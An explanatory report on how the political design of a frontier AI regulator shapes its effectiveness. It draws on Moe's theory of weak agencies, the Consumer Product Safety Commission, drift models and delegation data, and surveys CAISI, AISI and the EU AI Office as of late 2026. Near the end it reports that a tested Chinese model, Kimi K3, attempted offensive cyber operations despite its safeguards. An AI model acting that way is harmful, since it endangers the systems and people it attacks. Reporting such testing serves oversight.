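# How the political design of a new regulator shapes its effectiveness on frontier AI

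## What does a frontier AI regulator have to do, and what can its designers choose?

A regulator is a public body that supervises an industry using powers a legislature has given it. Most rich countries have one for medicines, one for banks and one for aircraft. People have debated since 2023 whether the companies that build the most capable AI systems need one too. OpenAI itself was calling for licences on powerful models that year, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of nine schemes for governing frontier AI. The political design of such a body covers what it may do, who runs it, who pays for it and who can overrule it. Legislators, officials and interest groups settle these points by bargaining over the founding law, and some of them would prefer a weak regulator or none.

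### A few rich, fast companies

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The same model can write software, summarise a contract and help plan a chemistry experiment, so nobody can list its uses in advance. "Most capable" is too vague for a statute, so legislators have mostly set thresholds based on the computation used in training. Illinois, like California and New York before it, covers models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and puts heavier duties on developers with revenue above $500 million a year, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary. In the European Union, the heaviest duties start at 10^25 operations, and officials can also designate smaller models. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI was tracking three models above the American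 threshold and about fifteen between the two thresholds. These counts are outsiders' estimates, and a regulator entitled to demand the figures from developers might well arrive at a different count.

Computation is only a proxy for danger, and probably a worsening one. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that no research ties the 10^26 threshold to catastrophic risk; supporters chose it to cover the generation after GPT-4. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which owed its gains to reinforcement learning and to extra computation when a user asks a question. The smaller o1-mini almost certainly fell below the threshold, yet it outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding. Computation is also hard to measure. It is unclear whether to include the computation that generates synthetic training data, or whether to count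 the repeated part twice when a training run crashes and restarts from a checkpoint. Ball and Ramakrishnan would cover companies instead, for example any that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. A company's budget changes more slowly than its training methods, and a generalist can follow it.

By one estimate, five to ten American companies are at the frontier, building systems that cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Regulating them looks more like supervising banks than approving drugs. Drug development is slow, its methods change little from year to year, and a pill already on the shelf does not usually become more dangerous because of something the manufacturer does next. Officials can therefore examine the product and then mostly leave it alone. At a bank, a lapse in internal processes can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight,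 so supervisors monitor the whole firm continuously. Frontier AI also seems to move faster than banking. OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-sized o1 in mathematics and coding within a few months of o1's release. A rule that takes two years to write may describe a technique that developers have already dropped.

Having so few companies to watch is partly an advantage, because a modest staff could know every one of them well, which no food inspectorate can hope to do. But those companies also hold most of the evidence about their own models, and ordinary penalties barely affect them. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, observes that fines from an enforcer such as the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) are little more than a routine expense for the largest technology firms. Regulators everywhere also deal with the same companies. CSIS found that Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and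 OpenAI had been among the main industry voices on all the schemes it compared.

### The tasks

A regulator might have any or all of six tasks. The table gives a rough comparison of what they require, which differs a good deal.

| Task | Access | Skill | Speed | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | Developers' safety plans and test results | Engineers working with lawyers | Months, then regular revision | Authority to issue binding rules |
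| Testing models | The model itself, before release | Specialists in cyber-attack, biology and model behaviour | Days or weeks, within the release schedule | A right to the model, or the developer's consent |
| Receiving incident reports | Prompt notice from developers, staff and the public | Analysts who can tell a glitch from a warning | Hours or days | A duty to report, with penalties |
| Inspecting | Records, logs, premises, employees | Investigators and security engineers | Weeks, sometimes without notice | Subpoena or an equivalent |
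| Ordering changes | Evidence that will survive an appeal | Judgement about which fix will work | Days, if harm is under way | Enforceable orders |
| Blocking a release | The model and its risk assessment, before launch | All of the above | Before the launch date | Licensing, pre-market approval or an emergency stop |

Standards have caused the least trouble. All nine schemes in the CSIS comparison have developers write a safety plan, assess a model's risks, reduce them, and publish at least a redacted version of the plan. Incident reporting is nearly as common, though the deadlines vary. New York allows 72 hours. California and Illinois allow 15 days, cut to 24 hours where someone faces imminent death or serious injury. The EU's code of practice sets deadlines of two, five, ten or fifteen days, depending on the kind of harm. Such deadlines presume that someone will receive the reports and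 be able to read them, so New York's new AI office must set up a channel for developers and the public, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

States agree less on whether outsiders should be able to inspect developers for themselves. California's legislators added mandatory third-party evaluation to their bill in July 2025 but removed it before the final text, and New York's dropped a similar requirement after fierce opposition. Illinois kept its requirement and will mandate an independent audit every year, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains. A government inspector needs the power to demand information, rather than relying on a company's invitation as an auditor does. The FTC, for instance, can subpoena documents and testimony, and it can order companies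 to supply information for a general study of an industry even when it suspects no offence. The AI Now Institute lists both among the powers that a new AI agency could adopt.

Designers can also give a regulator the power to block products. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a drug off the market until it approves it, and the AI Now Institute attributes the agency's strength to this control over market entry. AI products need no comparable approval before they reach customers. In 2024 California's legislature passed a related measure, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and CSIS found no such provision in the later California, New York, Illinois or Michigan bills. In September 2026 Senate negotiators were working on a draft bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan,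 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Two weeks later the negotiations were stuck (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

Timing makes this task harder than the drug comparison suggests. If a model develops dangerous properties, it is likely to do so during training, which Ball and Ramakrishnan note is also when those properties are hardest to establish. A developer can also use a model internally well before any launch, so a regulator that reviews models only at launch may act too late.

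### Why a legislature hands the work over

Delegation means that a legislature gives part of its authority to an agency, a standing government body with its own staff and powers defined by statute. A legislature could in principle write every testing rule itself, but it rarely tries. Many legislators have little expertise in AI and little time to acquire it, and amending a statute is slow even when everyone agrees that it is out of date. In a November 2026 letter, Colorado's Democratic senator John Hickenlooper complained that the Senate was "acting too slowly" on AI (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). Someone must also make prompt decisions about individual models, and legislatures are poorly suited to deciding single cases.

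The EU and an abandoned draft of California's law took different approaches to models that fall below the computation threshold but turn out to be dangerous. The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can designate such a model and bring it under the strictest duties. Under the California draft, the state's attorney general would have sent the legislature a report and a proposal, and the developer would not have been covered until a new statute passed. CSIS calls the Californian route much longer, though more democratic, which seems fair. Delegating the decision to a regulator adds speed and expertise but takes some control away from elected officials.

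Recent Supreme Court rulings have made it harder for American agencies to rely on broadly worded statutes. Until 2024, courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* ended that practice, and judges now interpret the statute themselves. An earlier case, *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), requires clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of vast economic and political significance. If a law covered models posing "serious risk" and the agency applied it to a small model, the developer could sue, and the court would not have to defer to the agency's reading unless Congress had expressly given the agency the job of defining the term. The AI Now Institute therefore advises drafters to make the delegation explicit, but warns that a court could still hold that Congress had given away its lawmaking power.

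### The structural choices

Whoever writes the founding law must also decide what sort of body receives the authority. Eight of these structural choices matter most for frontier AI.

The most visible design choice is whether the regulator stands alone or sits inside an existing department. New York put its office, which has the power to write rules, inside the Department of Financial Services, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois assigned its law to the state's emergency management and homeland security agency. Very similar duties will therefore fall to bank supervisors in one state and disaster planners in the other, who will probably read a safety plan differently. A standalone agency avoids inheriting a parent department's habits, but it has to settle jurisdiction with every agency that already deals with AI.

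Leadership can mean one director or a commission of several members, often with staggered terms and seats for both parties. A director can act faster, but one election is less likely to replace an entire commission. A related choice is whether the president or governor may dismiss the leaders at will or only for stated causes such as neglect of duty, which is known as removal protection. At the federal level, that protection rests on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 Supreme Court decision. *A Research Agenda to Inform Policy Design for a New Digital Regulator* (Lenhart and Ramzanali, 2026) cites the legal challenges to that decision as one reason to revisit whether a commission or a single director works better. Lenhart and Ramzanali had documented more than 20 proposals and analyses of a new digital agency and brought many of their authors together for a day, but the meeting did not settle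 the question.

A regulator's funding may come from annual appropriations by the legislature, fees on the industry, or another public source. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, draws its money from the Federal Reserve. Fees avoid an annual budget fight, but they can come with obligations. The AI Now Institute cites a 2022 estimate that company fees paid for 65 percent of the FDA's work. The agency negotiates the terms of this funding with the industry every five years.

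Staffing rules determine what the regulator may pay, how fast it may hire, and where its staff may work before joining and after leaving. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect technical competence to stay scarce in government even with unlimited funds.

Procedure is the set of steps a regulator must take before it can act. Most binding US federal rules go through notice and comment, in which the agency publishes a draft, takes public comments and responds to them before the rule takes effect. Courts can review the final rule. Guidance is quicker to issue but is not legally binding. The law can also set deadlines, require advisory committees, or allow more people to sue.

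Staff use the regulator's mission to decide what to prioritize when aims conflict. The mission may be safety alone, or safety together with promoting the industry or serving national security. Two name changes hint at shifts in mission. The British AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI), and its American counterpart, the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

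The last choice is how to divide the work between public and private bodies. Civil servants can do it all, the government can supervise a self-regulatory organisation through which the industry writes and enforces binding rules, or it can license independent verification organisations to judge each developer. Designers can also combine these forms, as in Illinois, where a state agency is in charge and private auditors do the yearly check.

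### Four tests of effectiveness

"Effective" can mean almost anything, so it helps to fix four tests.

- Technical competence: staff can form their own judgement of a frontier model, without taking the developer's word for it, while that judgement is still of use.
- Power to act: the body can make an unwilling developer hand something over, change something or wait.
- Resistance to industry: its decisions hold up when developers lobby, sue, hire away its staff or withdraw cooperation. The long-run failure is capture, a lasting shift of regulation toward the industry's interests and away from the public's, brought about by the industry itself.
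- Resistance to partisan use: a president or party cannot turn the body against disfavoured companies, or switch it off, for reasons that have nothing to do with risk.

The fourth raises an additional problem in AI, because models produce speech. Officials who decide which outputs are "safe" or "accurate" face the same disputes as those who try to oversee social media moderation, and a regulator that can delay a model's release has some leverage over what the model will tell people about politics.

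A body can do well on one of these tests and badly on the next. CAISI, for example, is close to being a testing office that no developer has to obey. It has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, but CSIS describes the June 2026 federal framework for such access as voluntary. If CAISI's testers correctly found that a new model could break into hospital networks, they would have shown competence. They could warn the developer and the White House, but a voluntary agreement would give them no power to stop the launch. This weakness also affects the third test, because an office that sees models only by consent has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies that grant it. Giving the office a veto would fix this, but it would also give whichever party holds the presidency more reason to want control of the office.

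A government can also exercise power over frontier AI without a dedicated AI regulator. On June 12, 2026, the US federal government used an export-control directive to block non-US citizens from accessing two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

### Where things stand in December 2026

Congress has passed no comprehensive statute on frontier AI, but several bills are pending. The FRONTIER Act would require independent audits and incident reports, with duties scaled to the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Another bill, which a House committee advanced in June, would put CAISI into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Any bills that fail to pass before the new Congress convenes in January will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Chris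 Van Hollen, who is running to lead them in the Senate, has promised to push for mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies (Giella, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*, 2026). States have acted before Congress. California's law took effect on January 1, 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025), and those of New York and Illinois follow on January 1, 2027. Crowell & Moring judges that the three laws together already amount to a national compliance standard. Abroad, Britain's AISI tests frontier models, and the EU AI Office supervises their developers under the EU AI Act.

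## Why do legislatures create regulators that are meant to be weak?

Few of the people who bargain over a founding law want an agency that would pass all four tests of effectiveness. The political scientist Terry Moe explained why in "The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure" (1989), a book chapter on how American agencies get their form. "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective," he wrote (quoted at the start of Wikisum's *Moe*, a summary by graduate students). Moe thought that the people who choose an agency's structure have other aims, and that they agree in advance to much of its later failure.

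### Moe's argument

Moe starts with interest groups. Politicians matter less in his account because they mostly supply the structures that organised groups demand. Suppose consumer advocates have just won a majority in Congress, and assume for now that they have no opponents and will never lose an election. They still can't control officials completely through rules, because officials will always know more about their own work than the advocates do. It therefore makes sense for the advocates to hire professionals, whose training makes their conduct fairly predictable, and to leave them a reasonable amount of freedom.

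The winners of an election know that their opponents may one day run any agency they create. This political uncertainty gives them a reason to restrict the agency while they can. They write a detailed mandate and rigid decision procedures, keep political appointees few, leave out provisions for oversight, place the agency in a friendly part of the government, and let courts settle disputes that politicians might otherwise settle. These restrictions make the agency harder to misuse, but also harder to use for its intended purpose. If a law requires an AI regulator to test models for five listed hazards, a hostile president cannot easily order it to stop, but its engineers cannot add a sixth when they find one.

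The winners also need votes. A bill in Congress has to survive committees, two chambers and a possible veto, so its supporters usually have to make concessions to some people who dislike the whole idea. In Moe's account, these opponents want structures that "work against effective performance". They ask for political appointees whom a friendlier president can replace, rights to present evidence, to appeal and to delay, and a requirement that the agency justify its decisions with "objective" assessments of the consequences. Such requests sound fair, and many of them are, so a toy manufacturer's lobbyist can argue for a hearing without having to defend dangerous toys.

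Supporters and opponents of a regulator sometimes want the same clause. Supporters like court review because it keeps politicians away from the agency's decisions, and opponents like it because it lets companies challenge those decisions. A reader of the statute often cannot tell which side asked for a clause.

Moe does not expect legislators to repair the damage. Serious oversight takes a lot of time and wins few votes, and if a legislator could really steer an agency, both sides would lobby them after every decision. Legislators prefer what Moe calls particularised control, the ability to step in for a particular constituent or company.

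The president comes closest to wanting an effective agency, since voters and historians judge presidents on how the whole government performs. But a president also wants a coherent hierarchy that takes direction from the White House, and the agency's supporters fear that control in the hands of the next president. If the founding law denies presidents that control, they add their own layer of appointees and review. The agency's career staff then join the bargaining to protect their own jobs and independence. The bargaining never quite ends, though Moe thought the first round usually mattered most, because provisions in the founding law are hard to remove.

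### The Consumer Product Safety Commission

Moe applied the argument to three agencies of the early 1970s, including the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which regulates household products such as toys, cribs and lawn mowers. Congress created it in October 1972, when the consumer movement was near the height of its influence. The Nixon administration wanted to keep product safety inside the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, under the president's appointees, but consumer advocates got the independent commission they wanted.

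The Consumer Product Safety Act gave the commission five members with staggered seven-year terms, no more than three of them from one party. The president could dismiss a member only for neglect of duty or malfeasance. The commission had to send its budget request to Congress and the White House at the same time, so that the president's budget office could not cut it first without Congress knowing. Anyone could petition for a safety rule. The commission then had 120 days to answer, and a disappointed petitioner could sue. Supporters who expected to lose power would want provisions much like these, which shielded the commission from the president and gave consumer groups a way to force it to act.

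The statute also gave business some of what it wanted. When the commission decided that a product needed a safety standard, it had to publish a notice inviting outsiders to submit an existing standard or offer to draft a new one, and then choose among the competent offers. The chosen drafter had 150 days, which the commission could extend. The commission's own staff could draft the standard only in limited circumstances, such as when nobody suitable came forward. Consumer groups could bid too, but most lacked the engineers and test laboratories that trade associations already had.

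The process was also slow. In 1973 the mower industry's trade association petitioned for a power mower standard. Consumers Union, the publisher of *Consumer Reports*, won the job of drafting it, and the commission issued its final rule in 1979.

Another clause limited what the commission could tell the public. Before it released information that identified a manufacturer, it had to give the company 30 days' notice and a chance to comment, and take reasonable steps to make sure that the information was accurate and the release fair. In 1980, in a case about accident reports on television sets, the Supreme Court held that these limits applied even when people requested records under the Freedom of Information Act. The clause is easy to defend, because a company has a real interest in not being named in a false report. But it also greatly slowed public warnings, which the commission could issue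 far faster than rules. An AI regulator under the same clause would have to wait a month before naming the model involved in an incident.

Ronald Reagan's administration wanted to abolish the commission in 1981. Congress kept it but used that year's budget law to rewrite its powers. The law scrapped the outside-drafting process and told the commission to rely on voluntary industry standards whenever these would adequately reduce the risk and companies would probably comply. Before issuing a mandatory rule, the commission now had to find that the benefits bore a reasonable relationship to the costs and that no less burdensome requirement would do. Congress also tightened the limits on disclosure and repealed the special right to petition, so consumer advocates lost that right at about the time they had expected to need it. The commissioners kept their protection from dismissal, but it could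 not stop Congress from changing the law. Moe concluded that structure at the CPSC was "a means of political attack and defense".

The design of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which Congress created in 1970 to regulate workplace hazards, was also a compromise, in this case between labour unions and business. The unions expected to lose influence later, so they put in mechanisms to force the agency to act. Business got the work split up, so that OSHA writes and enforces standards inside the Labor Department, while the research institute is in a different department and a separate commission hears appeals. According to de Figueiredo's *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation* (2001), Moe thought that concessions of this kind had crippled the agency.

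President Nixon assembled the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 1970 from existing offices, without a founding statute. Congress then wrote many deadlines and rights to sue into individual environmental laws, and presidents built up their own review of the agency's rules. Moe called the outcome a "confounding mixture of congressional and presidential bureaucracy".

### Two kinds of drift

An agency can also depart from its founders' deal without being sabotaged. Political scientists call this bureaucratic drift, and Epstein and O'Halloran (1999) explain why it is hard to stop in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*. Except in the rare case where Congress overrides a veto, the House, the Senate and the president must all agree to change an agency's decision by statute. The agency can therefore move policy to any point that at least one of them will defend.

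For example, suppose a law requires developers to give an AI regulator time to test each model before release. The House wants two weeks, the Senate four and the president eight. They agree on four but don't write the number into the statute. The regulator's staff want ten. If they demanded ten, all three would agree to cut it. If they demanded eight, the president would veto any bill to lower it, so the requirement would stay at eight weeks, twice what the three had agreed on.

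Congress can prevent this by setting a range in the statute. If the law said "between three and five weeks", the staff could not choose more than five, and the courts would enforce that limit. Epstein and O'Halloran give the example of farm price supports, which a law might require officials to set between 60 and 90 percent of a benchmark.

Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle, in a 1989 commentary in the *Virginia Law Review*, drew attention to a different danger, which became known as coalitional drift. Even if officials are loyal to the original deal, the politicians above them may be replaced by others who use their control to undo the deal. *Designing Agencies* (Gersen 2011) calls this legislative drift.

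The obvious protections against these two dangers conflict. A coalition can hold officials to the deal by making them depend on elected politicians through annual budgets, frequent hearings and dismissal at will, but its opponents gain the same controls if they win the next election. If the coalition instead gives the agency its own income and its leaders fixed terms, later politicians have less control over the agency, but so does the coalition. An AI regulator protected in this way might resist a president who wanted to go easy on a favoured developer, but it might also spend ten years on the wrong risk while its founders could do little to correct it.

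Some methods reduce both dangers at once. Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued that procedures can do this by giving the groups that the law was meant to help a lasting role in the agency's decisions. A very detailed statute does it more directly. If Congress had written a limit of one part per million for airborne benzene into the workplace safety law, neither the officials nor a new president could have changed it without another law. But the legislature then loses most of the expertise and flexibility it sought by delegating. That may be tolerable for benzene, which stays the same, but less so for frontier models, which keep changing.

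Protecting a regulator by statute also depends on the statute being hard to repeal, as it is in Congress. In a parliamentary system, the party that wins an election usually controls both the executive and the legislature, so it can repeal its predecessor's protections. De Figueiredo takes this point from Moe and Michael Caldwell, who compared the two systems in 1994. The same clauses would therefore protect a regulator less in Britain than in the United States.

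### When insulation pays

A calculation with invented numbers shows when a coalition would choose to insulate its agency. Suppose a responsive agency does whatever the current government wants, so it is worth 1 to the coalition in each year the coalition governs and 0 in each year its opponents do. An insulated agency does the same thing under every government, but less well because of the procedures and restrictions that protect it. It is worth *q* to the coalition every year, where *q* is between 0 and 1.

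If opponents govern with probability *p*, the responsive agency is worth an average of (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × 0 = 1 − *p*. Insulation is the better choice when *q* > 1 − *p*. With *q* = 0.6, the coalition should insulate the agency if it thinks its opponents will govern more than 40 percent of the time.

Now suppose the coalition needs its opponents' votes for the insulated version, and the opponents ask for extra appeals and a slower way of setting standards. These concessions lower *q* to 0.45.

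| Chance that opponents govern (*p*) | Responsive agency (1 − *p*) | Insulated agency (*q* = 0.6) | Insulated agency after the concession (*q* = 0.45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.45 |

The concession reduces the agency's value to the coalition by 0.15 every year, even when the coalition governs. It also raises the threshold above which insulation is the better choice from *p* = 0.4 to *p* = 0.55, so a coalition that expects to govern half the time should now choose a responsive agency. A coalition that expects to be out of power 80 percent of the time should still insulate. If no bill can pass without the concession, the alternative is no agency, which is worth 0, so even an agency with *q* = 0.1 is better. People who sincerely want a strong regulator can therefore reasonably vote for a weak one.

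The calculation assumes that opponents do not respond to what the group in power does. De Figueiredo's model lets them respond. Two groups compete repeatedly for power, and whichever wins may overturn the other's programme or leave it alone. A group gets 1 in a period when only its own programme is running, and a smaller amount, β, when both are. If either ever overturns the other's programme, the other retaliates at every later opportunity. Let γ be a group's chance of winning each election, and δ the weight it puts on the next period relative to this one. The group will leave its rival's programme alone only if β is at least 1 − δ(1 − γ). With δ = 0.9 and even elections, each side needs β to be at least 0.55. A side that wins 80 percent of the time needs at least 0.82, because its rival has fewer chances to retaliate.

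So close elections can make peace easier. This seems to contradict Moe, partly because the two use different ideas of uncertainty. De Figueiredo measures it by how close an election is, whereas Moe can also be read as worrying about the chance of losing, which is what *p* measures above. When de Figueiredo adds the option to insulate, a group becomes more likely to use it as its electoral prospects get worse. He also points out that consumers and environmentalists, the groups behind the CPSC and the EPA, had usually been shut out of power. Insulation was therefore especially attractive in Moe's cases, but a dominant industry writing a law for itself might not use it.

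Insulation also may not have to make an agency worse. Gersen describes the usual case for independent central banks, which is that experts do better work when they are free from short-term political pressure. He also reports an argument that Congress may give an agency more money and discretion if the president cannot easily dismiss its leaders, because Congress then has less reason to fear how the president will use them. In either case, *q* might be higher than Moe would expect. The effect probably depends on which protection the coalition chooses. A rigid list of approved tests could greatly hinder the agency's engineers, while a fixed term for the director hardly affects them.

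### What Congress has actually delegated

The theory implies that legislators should delegate less power to an agency when they distrust whoever will run it. Epstein and O'Halloran tested this on 257 major federal laws passed between 1947 and 1992. They started from an existing list of important postwar legislation, added laws from one more Congress, and dropped treaties, constitutional amendments and laws with too little summary information.

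For each law, they counted the major provisions in the *Congressional Quarterly* summary and calculated the share that gave discretion to the executive. They then checked for 14 kinds of constraint, such as spending limits, required hearings, appeals and the need for another agency's approval. The score is the share of delegating provisions, reduced in proportion to the number of kinds of constraint. If half of a law's provisions delegate authority and it contains seven of the 14 kinds of constraint, its score is 0.5 − (7/14 × 0.5), or 0.25. A score of 1 would mean that every provision delegated authority and the law contained none of the constraints.

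The average score was only 0.18, and nine laws scored above 0.5. Twenty-five laws delegated nothing, many of them about taxes, Social Security or the minimum wage, where legislators like to control the details themselves. Constraints on agencies were common. Seventy-nine percent of the laws prescribed how the agency must make rules or decide cases, beyond the general requirements of administrative law, and 46 percent temporarily exempted some group from regulation. Over the period, the share of provisions that delegated authority stayed roughly constant while the constraints increased.

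The score was 0.04 lower under divided government, when the president's party did not control both chambers. This estimate held up under different measures of the subject's complexity. The drop is about a fifth of the average score but only a quarter of the standard deviation, so much of the variation between laws had other sources. Congress also delegated more on complex subjects, as measured by how many hearings the relevant committees held.

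These results fit the theory, though they cannot show that anybody meant an agency to fail. The score gives trivial and vital provisions the same weight. Low discretion is also not the same as weakness, since a law that requires an agency to punish a dangerous product scores low but may be severe. The study does support the narrower claim that distrust between the branches affects the text of laws. From January 2027 a Democratic Congress will face a Republican president, which on this evidence points towards an AI law with tighter limits on the executive, although the complexity of the subject points towards looser ones.

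According to Gersen, Craig Volden found that American state legislatures used insulated boards more as political uncertainty grew. At the federal level, David Lewis found more insulation when a strong majority in Congress faced a president of the other party.

### Agencies that outgrew their design

Daniel Carpenter's history *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001) is evidence that an agency can outgrow the political bargain that founded it. Carpenter studied American federal departments between 1862 and 1928 and found that a few came to make policy largely on their own initiative, with politicians following, though no founding law had granted them this freedom. Their leaders earned it by building a reputation for doing something valuable that no one else could do, and by winning allies in so many different groups that no party could treat the agency as belonging to its opponents.

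Harvey Wiley, the chief chemist at the Department of Agriculture, is one of Carpenter's cases. He fed common preservatives to volunteers to see whether they fell ill, and courted women's clubs, doctors and journalists. When Congress passed the Pure Food and Drug Act in 1906, it gave Wiley's bureau the job of examining suspect products. Gifford Pinchot did something similar with forestry, and in 1905 Congress moved the national forest reserves from the Interior Department to his office in Agriculture. The Interior Department answered to the same Congress and had much the same constitutional position, but never built a comparable reputation.

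Carpenter's later book, *Reputation and Power* (2010), traces the same process in a modern regulator, the FDA. Under a 1938 law, a new drug could go on sale unless the agency objected within a set time. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, kept objecting to thalidomide in 1960 and 1961 because the safety evidence did not satisfy her. The drug turned out to have caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. In 1962 Congress required the agency's approval before sale and made companies prove that their drugs worked. The agency's reputation had helped it gain powers that the 1938 law did not provide.

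This weakens Moe's idea that a regulator's first structure decides nearly everything, but it does less damage to his account of the first bargain. Kelsey could delay thalidomide only because the 1938 law let the FDA object. An official with no right to see the application could have had the same doubts but been unable to act on them. Reputation also takes time to build, and the agencies Carpenter studied had decades. For frontier AI, the hopeful reading is that a testing office with few legal powers could gain more by being publicly right about something important. It would need access to the models first, and it might need a disaster somewhere to prove it right.

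### Sabotage or mistake?

Some regulators may be badly structured by accident. Legislators copy clauses from older laws, staff finish drafts overnight, and people who agree on the goal misjudge how a procedure will work. In *Structuring Regulators*, Carrigan and Poole (2015) reviewed research on how structure affects regulators. They found that every choice they examined involved a trade-off, and that the people leading design efforts commonly fail to recognise these trade-offs. They also describe many participants in the bargaining as caring little about how the policy will be carried out. Such indifference could produce a clumsy agency even if nobody intended one.

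The text of a law rarely shows whether legislators meant the regulator to be weak. The abandoned California draft would have sent each dangerous smaller model back to the legislature. Opponents may have added that requirement as an obstacle, or it may equally have reflected a sincere belief that elected people should decide. Better evidence comes from records of who proposed a clause, who threatened to vote against the bill without it, and who had already warned about its effects.

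How legislators respond once a clause's damage is plain can also help show whether it was a mistake or a concession. Most of the original bargainers should be willing to fix a mistake, while the beneficiaries of a concession should defend it or demand something in exchange. The evidence from the CPSC is mixed. After less than a decade of poor results, Congress dropped the rule that outsiders draft standards, as we would expect if the rule was a mistake. But it replaced the rule with a preference for the industry's voluntary standards and a heavier burden of proof for mandatory ones, and it strengthened the limits on disclosure at the same time. Haste cannot easily explain why all these changes favoured industry.

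## How are the existing government AI bodies built, and how has that worked?

Joe Biden's administration and Rishi Sunak's government set up CAISI and AISI, the American and British offices that test frontier models, by executive decision within days of each other in autumn 2023. Neither had to win over opponents in a legislature, so the offices don't have the built-in delays of the Consumer Product Safety Commission. But a later government can rearrange either office without passing a law. The EU AI Office gets its powers from the EU AI Act, which the European Parliament and the member states' governments spent years negotiating.

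Published figures for the two testing offices put AISI's budget at about six to eight times CAISI's. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News, reports that CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million and AISI's at almost six times that. Its CAISI figure is higher because it includes half of a two-year $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. Both comparisons imply that AISI gets roughly $80 million to $90 million a year.

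| | CAISI (US) | AISI (UK) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Executive decision | Executive decision | EU AI Act |
| Place in government | Inside a standards agency in the Commerce Department | Inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Inside the European Commission |
| Head | Acting director since July 2026 | Interim director appointed in September 2025 | A director who answers to the Commission's leadership |
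| Budget | $10 million a year, plus about $5 million from a loan | Roughly $80–90 million a year | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Staff | Less than a third of AISI's | More than three times CAISI's | 36 in the unit that evaluates models |
| Access to models | By agreement with developers | By agreement with developers | Can demand it |
| Power to compel | None | None | Can demand documents, order changes, withdraw models and impose fines |
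| Work so far | Tests before release; public reports on Chinese models | Tests before release; vulnerabilities that developers acknowledge | Formal questions to more than 30 developers |

### CAISI loses its leaders and its public voice

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards but does not regulate companies. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in August 2024 to give it access to their models. That November, it and its British counterpart published a joint test of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to a timeline on the EA Crux Project, an online wiki. Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but the institute survived. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI. He wanted it to focus more on the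 potential of commercial AI, though it would keep testing for safety and vulnerabilities, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025).

CAISI lost two directors in 2026. Collin Burns, a respected researcher who had worked at Anthropic, became director in April. The White House removed him four days later, according to Transformer partly because of the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, as Bennet reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training language models on human feedback and CAISI's head of AI safety, left at about the same time. Shortly before Fall and Christiano left, Transformer had described CAISI's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington.

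Meanwhile the public could see less of the office's work. On May 5 the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, but it then deleted the details from its website without explanation, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI*. On June 2 Trump signed an executive order that gave an important part of the testing to other agencies. It directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's main cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring what models can do in cyber-attacks, and to decide which models to cover (Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter*, 2026). That month officials also told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they put the order into effect, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story summarised in Gizmodo's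 *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

The centre still publishes some of its research, although the Associated Press wrote that it had stopped. On July 17 NIST (2026) released CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. NIST's publication list also includes later work on two more Chinese models, guidance on handling incidents, and a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people carry out harmful tasks. CAISI tested one of those models, Kimi K3, with AISI, and NIST reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. But all the model assessments listed since June concern Chinese systems. Even these have become narrower, according to the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026), who asked Lutnick in an August letter why CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship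 in Chinese models.

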